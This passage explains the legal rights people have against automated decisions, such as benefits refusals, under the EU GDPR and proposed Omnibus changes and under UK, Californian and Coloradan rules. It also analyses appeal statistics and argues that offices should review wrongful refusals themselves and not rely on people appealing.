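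The Commission wants to reduce the regulatory load on businesses and public authorities and make the EU more competitive. Its examples of abuse include provoking a refusal in order to demand compensation and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. It argues that organisations need a lower burden of proof because they can rarely know a requester's intentions. According to Turki, the Commission estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure covers the whole package, so it does not show how much limiting access requests would save.

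The German employers' federation BDA (2026) supports the limit but wants binding criteria for excessive requests in the law itself, whereas the Commission had put its examples in the preamble. Clearer criteria could also help claimants, since a vague rule lets an organisation refuse a request and leave the claimant to go to court.

Opponents point out that people often need their data for another purpose. Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases for the European Trade Union Institute, including those against Uber and Ola. Turki reports that they concluded an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker wanted evidence for an employment dispute. A worker might then have to challenge the refusal before she could learn whether she had a case. This is a legal thought experiment by a trade union body, so it shows which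 arguments employers could make but not how often courts would accept them.

Verfassungsblog (2025) also considers a test of motive unworkable, because an organisation cannot know a person's true intention, and anyone can say they want to protect their data. It objects to the Commission's demand that people make specific requests. A claimant who received the first of the two letters could hardly ask for the income figure from her tax record, since she would not know that the tool had used it.

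The EU's data protection authorities proposed a compromise in February 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they welcomed a clearer definition of abuse but wanted it to depend on abusive intention, not on any purpose beyond data protection. The Council, which represents the member states, moved in this direction. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), under the position the Council adopted on 21 October, an organisation could treat a request as excessive if it demonstrated "an abusive intention", for example in a series of nearly identical requests meant only to cause harm.

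This would protect the Uber drivers better than the Commission's text, because wanting evidence for a dispute is not in itself abusive. But much depends on the examples that accompany the rule. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), also mentioned requests intended to adversely affect court proceedings or burden public authorities. A benefits office facing hundreds of requests after a faulty update might describe them as intended to burden it, even though each claimant had a good reason to ask.

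The Omnibus would also relax the duty to give people a general notice in some low-risk cases, such as when a craftsman handles a client's details. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a compromise text that excludes employment and dealings with public authorities from this exception, so recruiters and the benefits office would still have to inform people. The European Parliament has an equal say in the final law, and a draft report there proposed stronger privacy protections in June, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Until the Parliament and the Council agree, claimants and workers can still use the current right of access to collect evidence.

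## Handling objections and requests for human review

The claimant whose hours fell in January now has a letter showing that the office used last year's income. She writes back: "My hours have been cut. I enclose my payslip." She doesn't mention any law, so the benefits office has to work out which rights she is using. It then has to decide her claim again and check whether other claimants have the same problem.

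### Four rights

Article 21 of the GDPR lets a person object to an organisation's use of her data. Article 22(3) adds three rights for people who receive solely automated decisions.

| Right | Who can use it, and when | What the deployer must do |
|---|---|---|
| To object to the processing (Article 21) | Anyone whose data an organisation uses for a public task or its legitimate interests, at any time, for reasons arising from her own situation | Stop using the data, unless it has compelling grounds that outweigh her interests or needs the data for a legal claim |
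| To obtain human intervention (Article 22(3)) | Someone who has received a solely automated decision with serious effects, normally after the decision | Have a person with authority to change the decision look at it |
| To state her view (Article 22(3)) | The same person, normally after the decision | Let her add facts and arguments, and consider them |
| To contest the decision (Article 22(3)) | The same person, after the decision | Re-examine the decision on its merits and tell her the result |

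An objection under Article 21 concerns the use of data, so it rarely gets a claimant her benefit. If the office stopped using her tax record, it might have no proof that she qualifies. She could object only to the tool's profiling and ask a reviewer to decide without the score, but the office might reply that it can't handle 12,000 claims a month without the tool. Article 21 generally doesn't help against a bank that needs the data to decide on a contract, though it can apply to a credit agency that relies on its legitimate interests. But the right to object doesn't depend on how the decision was made, so a claimant can use it even if a reviewer really decided.

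The three rights in Article 22(3) overlap, but an office can respect one and neglect another. If the claimant states her view in a text box and nobody with authority reads it, she has not had human intervention. A reviewer might also reopen the file without giving her a chance to state her view. To deal with her challenge, the reviewer has to answer her argument that the office should have used her current income.

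According to the ICO's draft guidance on UK law, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), people who challenge a decision may in practice exercise all three of these rights at once. An office should therefore treat any letter that disputes a result as a request for all three, even if the claimant doesn't cite the relevant article.

Article 22(3) expressly guarantees the three rights only when an automated decision is based on a contract or on consent. When a law authorises the decision, as it would have to in the benefits office, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Under the GDPR's preamble, these should include human intervention and a way to challenge the decision, but the official handling the letter has to check what the national law provides.

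### When a reviewer has already signed

Suppose the tool refuses one claimant automatically, and a reviewer signs another claimant's refusal after five seconds. The first claimant can ask for a person to look at her case, but the office may tell the second that a person already has. To get the same rights, the second claimant would have to show that the reviewer had no real influence on the decision. The evidence for this, such as signing times and override rates, is in the office's records.

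UK law has the same gap, because the safeguards in Article 22C apply only if nobody was meaningfully involved in the decision. A deployer therefore has a reason to exaggerate its reviewers' role, as it does with the duty to explain the tool. The ICO distinguishes "human involvement" in making the decision from the "human intervention" that a person can request afterwards.

The gap is usually smaller for benefits than for loans or jobs, since many countries let claimants appeal an official refusal whether a person or a system made it, while rejected job applicants often have no such appeal.

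An organisation can close the gap by offering the same review to everyone it refuses, so that it doesn't have to argue about how much each reviewer contributed. Inside Privacy reports that the ICO's draft takes a similar approach to a related problem, encouraging organisations to apply the safeguards to all their automated decisions unless they can accurately tell which people a decision significantly affects.

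### Challenge, opt-out and appeal

According to Inside Privacy, the ICO describes the UK reform as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". In most cases it is now up to the affected person to object. California lets people opt out of some automated decisions in advance, while Colorado gives them a review after an unfavourable decision.

| | UK | California | Colorado |
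|---|---|---|---|
| When the right applies | Nobody was meaningfully involved in a significant decision | Technology replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | The output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome |
| What the person can ask for | A chance to state her view, human intervention and a challenge | An opt-out, or a human appeal if the business offers one instead | Correction of wrong data and human review |
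| Main limitation | Genuine involvement of a reviewer removes the right | Exceptions for admissions, hiring and work assignments | The business has to offer a review only if this is commercially reasonable |
| Start | 5 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, unless a court case delays it |

In the UK, an organisation that announces a decision must explain at the same time how to challenge it. According to the ICO, the organisation must act on a request without undue delay and within a month. It can take two more months if the case is complex or the person has made several requests, but it must tell the person about the extension within the first month. The organisation's own spot checks do not count as human intervention, because the person must be able to start the review.

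California's rules on automated decision-making technology start to apply in 2027, according to the state privacy regulator's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). A business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*. It also doesn't have to offer one for admissions, hiring or work assignments if its use of the technology does not cause unlawful discrimination, so a job applicant may have neither an opt-out nor an appeal.

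An opt-out can prevent a wrong decision, but the person has to choose before she knows the result. She may reject a tool that would have approved her, or accept one that will use the wrong figure for her income. An appeal comes after the decision, when she knows she was refused and may know why.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The deployer has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to describe the tool's role and explain how to ask for a review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay the new law.

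Suppose a lender's employee reads an application carefully, gives some weight to a low score and refuses the loan. The applicant would have no right to a second review under the UK or Californian rules, because the employee really made the decision. In Colorado the applicant could still ask for one, so Colorado's law covers most of the cases that the other two leave out.

But Colorado's right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a lender might argue that reviewing small loans costs too much. The law sets no deadline for the review. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the right, and until 2030 he generally has to give the lender 60 days to correct a violation first. The legislature funded an extra 0.4 of a full-time post in his department for the first budget year. He also has to adopt rules on the review by 1 January 2027, which could strengthen or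 weaken the right.

Unlike the Californian rules, Colorado's law covers insurance and public benefits (DLA Piper, 2026). However, most of the law does not apply to organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, except when they act as employers. The law also defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", so a state benefits office might argue that it is not a deployer.

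Correcting data would not have helped the claimant whose hours fell, because the tax record correctly shows what she earned last year. The mistake was using it for this year's claim. Colorado's right to correction also excludes predictions and scores, so she would need human review.

### The second review

In an earlier post on auditing AI, the ICO said that the GDPR safeguards cannot be "token gestures". The benefits office therefore has to organise the second review differently from the first.

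The office should give the file to someone who had no part in the first decision, because the first reviewer would have to admit an error to change the result. Neither the ICO's draft nor Colorado's law requires this. As in the parallel reviews described earlier, the new reviewer should reach her own answer first.

The second reviewer needs everything the tool and the first reviewer used, as well as the claimant's new payslip. The ICO expects her to consider both. If the payslip leaves a question open, such as whether the cut in hours is permanent, she should call the claimant. If she finds new evidence against the claim, she should let the claimant respond to it before deciding.

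The reviewer must also be able to replace the decision. If she could only send the claim back to the queue, the tool would read the same tax record and recommend another refusal. She should be able to enter the correct income, approve the claim and pay the benefit from the date the claimant first qualified.

Her letter then has to respond to the claimant's argument. "We used your income from last year, but the rules require your current income, so we have approved your claim" is enough for an approval. If she confirms the refusal, she should explain why the payslip did not change the result and where the claimant can appeal next. A second letter identical to the first suggests that nobody considered the payslip.

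A month's wait for a review is too long for someone who has to pay rent next week. If the office has stopped an existing payment, it can resume the payment until the review is finished. For a new claim, the office would have to make a provisional payment or review urgent claims within a few days. Provisional payments can also cause harm, because a claimant who loses may have to pay the money back. The office should therefore offer them where waiting would cause immediate harm, explain the risk of repayment and let the claimant decide.

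After approving the claim, the reviewer should tell whoever is responsible for the tool what went wrong. That person can search for other refusals in which the claim form or payslip shows a lower income than the tax record. Those claimants should get a new decision without having to write a letter.

### How many people appeal

The best recent figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that provide Medicare cover to older and disabled Americans. These plans require prior authorisation (the insurer's approval in advance) for some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, analyses data that insurers sent to the US government.

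Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the other 3.6 million stood. Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed decisions, about 380,000 in all, or 9% of all denials.

The 80% rate can't be assumed to hold for those 3.6 million cases, because patients and doctors probably appeal when they expect to win, so the remaining cases may be weaker. But if only one in ten of them was wrongly denied, about 360,000 people would have gone without an approval they should have received, nearly as many as won on appeal. KFF also notes that some first requests may have lacked the necessary documents. In those cases the insurer may have followed its rules both when it denied the request and when it later approved it, although the patient still waited longer for treatment.

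Appeal and reversal rates vary widely between insurers. At Kaiser, 1.6% of denials led to an appeal, compared with 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser reversed 51.0% of its appealed denials, and Centene reversed 95.5%. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its doctors may settle more disagreements before anyone files an appeal, but the data can't show whether this explains its low appeal rate.

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires prior authorisation for far fewer services. In 2022, 6.4% of its denials led to an appeal, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. For certain medical equipment, people appealed against 1.5% of denials and won 63.9% of their appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed against 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of their appeals. An office that looked for errors only where it received many appeals could therefore miss errors in services where people rarely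 appeal.

KFF's figures cover all denials, whether or not an algorithm played a part, so they don't isolate denials involving tools such as nH Predict. They do show that appeals can have a high success rate even when nobody re-examines millions of decisions.

### Why the success rate can mislead

Suppose an office with a less accurate tool issues 10,000 refusals, of which 1,500 are wrong. Appeals come from 8% of the people it wrongly refused and 2% of those it rightly refused. Reviewers overturn 80% of the wrong refusals that reach them and uphold all the right ones.

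| | Refusals | Appeals | Changed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,500 | 120 | 96 |
| Right | 8,500 | 170 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 290 | 96 |

A third of the appeals succeed, but reviewers correct only 96 of the 1,500 errors, or 6.4%. A manager cannot work out the error rate from the appeals alone. The true rate is 15% of refusals, but applying the appeal success rate to all refusals would give an estimate of 33%, and counting only successful appeals would give about 1%.

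Better reviewers would make little difference here. If they caught every wrongful refusal that reached them, they would correct 120 errors, still only 8% of all errors. If twice as many people in both groups appealed, reviewers would correct 192 errors, but they would have 580 appeals to read. To correct half of the errors with its current reviewers, the office would need appeals from 62.5% of the people it wrongly refused. Clearer letters and a simple form can increase appeals, but are unlikely to increase them that much.

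### Who has to act

To appeal, a claimant has to understand the refusal letter, find her payslip, write to the office and perhaps wait a month without money. This is easier for someone with savings and a friend who knows the benefit rules than for someone who has neither and doesn't read the language well. A right to human review that people have to request may therefore give the least help to those most harmed by a wrong refusal.

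Eugene Yu Ji makes a broader version of this argument in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*. By "opting" he means making a life-shaping choice, such as choosing a career, not opting out of a tool. He argues that people can appear to choose a path when a system has already determined which paths look realistic. Someone who accepts a recommendation or doesn't appeal a decision may appear to have agreed to it. Ji is particularly concerned about disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted advisers and less room for mistakes.

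Much of Ji's argument concerns people who are still working out what they want, whereas the claimant knows she wants the benefit. His point about costs and his warning against treating silence as consent apply to her more directly. But the paper is philosophical and has no data on who appeals, and KFF's figures do not distinguish rich patients from poor ones. The benefits office could find out who appeals by having experts examine a random sample of refusals, then comparing the wrongly refused people who appealed with those who did not.

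People may be unhappy with automation even when few of them appeal. According to the ICO (2026), 91% of UK adults have concerns about computers making important decisions without human input. Few of them will ever need to challenge such a decision, and we cannot tell from the survey how many would.

The office could review refusals without waiting for a request. At 25 minutes each, reviewing the 290 appeals in the example takes about 121 hours, while reviewing all 10,000 refusals would take about 4,170. If reviewers still caught 80% of the errors, they would correct 1,200 instead of 96. They would probably catch fewer, because nobody would have sent them a new payslip. They might also reverse some correct refusals, and reversing 5% of those would add 425 wrongful approvals. It therefore makes sense to start with refusals where the income records conflict or where the office is about to stop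 someone's existing payment.

Collective complaints move some of the work from the claimant to an organisation with more time and expertise. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a regulator or go to court on her behalf. EU countries may also allow such organisations to act without anyone's authorisation. An advice centre that sees 40 refusals based on old tax records can show a pattern that no single claimant could see, much as a French association did for Uber drivers. Collective complaints work less well for unusual mistakes, and a ruling may take years. Even if the office then changes its rule, past claimants get nothing unless it also reopens their cases.

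An office can use the few appeals it receives, like clusters of overrides, to find errors affecting people who didn't appeal. The ICO recommends monitoring the outcomes of reviews, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. Suppose 48 of the 96 successful appeals in the example involve a recent fall in working hours. If appeals corrected 6.4% of these errors, the same share as for all errors, the office wrongly refused about 750 people whose hours had recently fallen. It can search its records for the rest and correct their claims together.

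The office still needs to check refusals that nobody challenged. Reviewing a random sample of 400 would take about 167 hours and would estimate the error rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. The sample would probably contain around 60 errors. If it reveals a fault that no appeal had mentioned, the office should reopen the affected claims and waive any appeal deadline, because many of those claimants will have missed it believing the refusal was correct.
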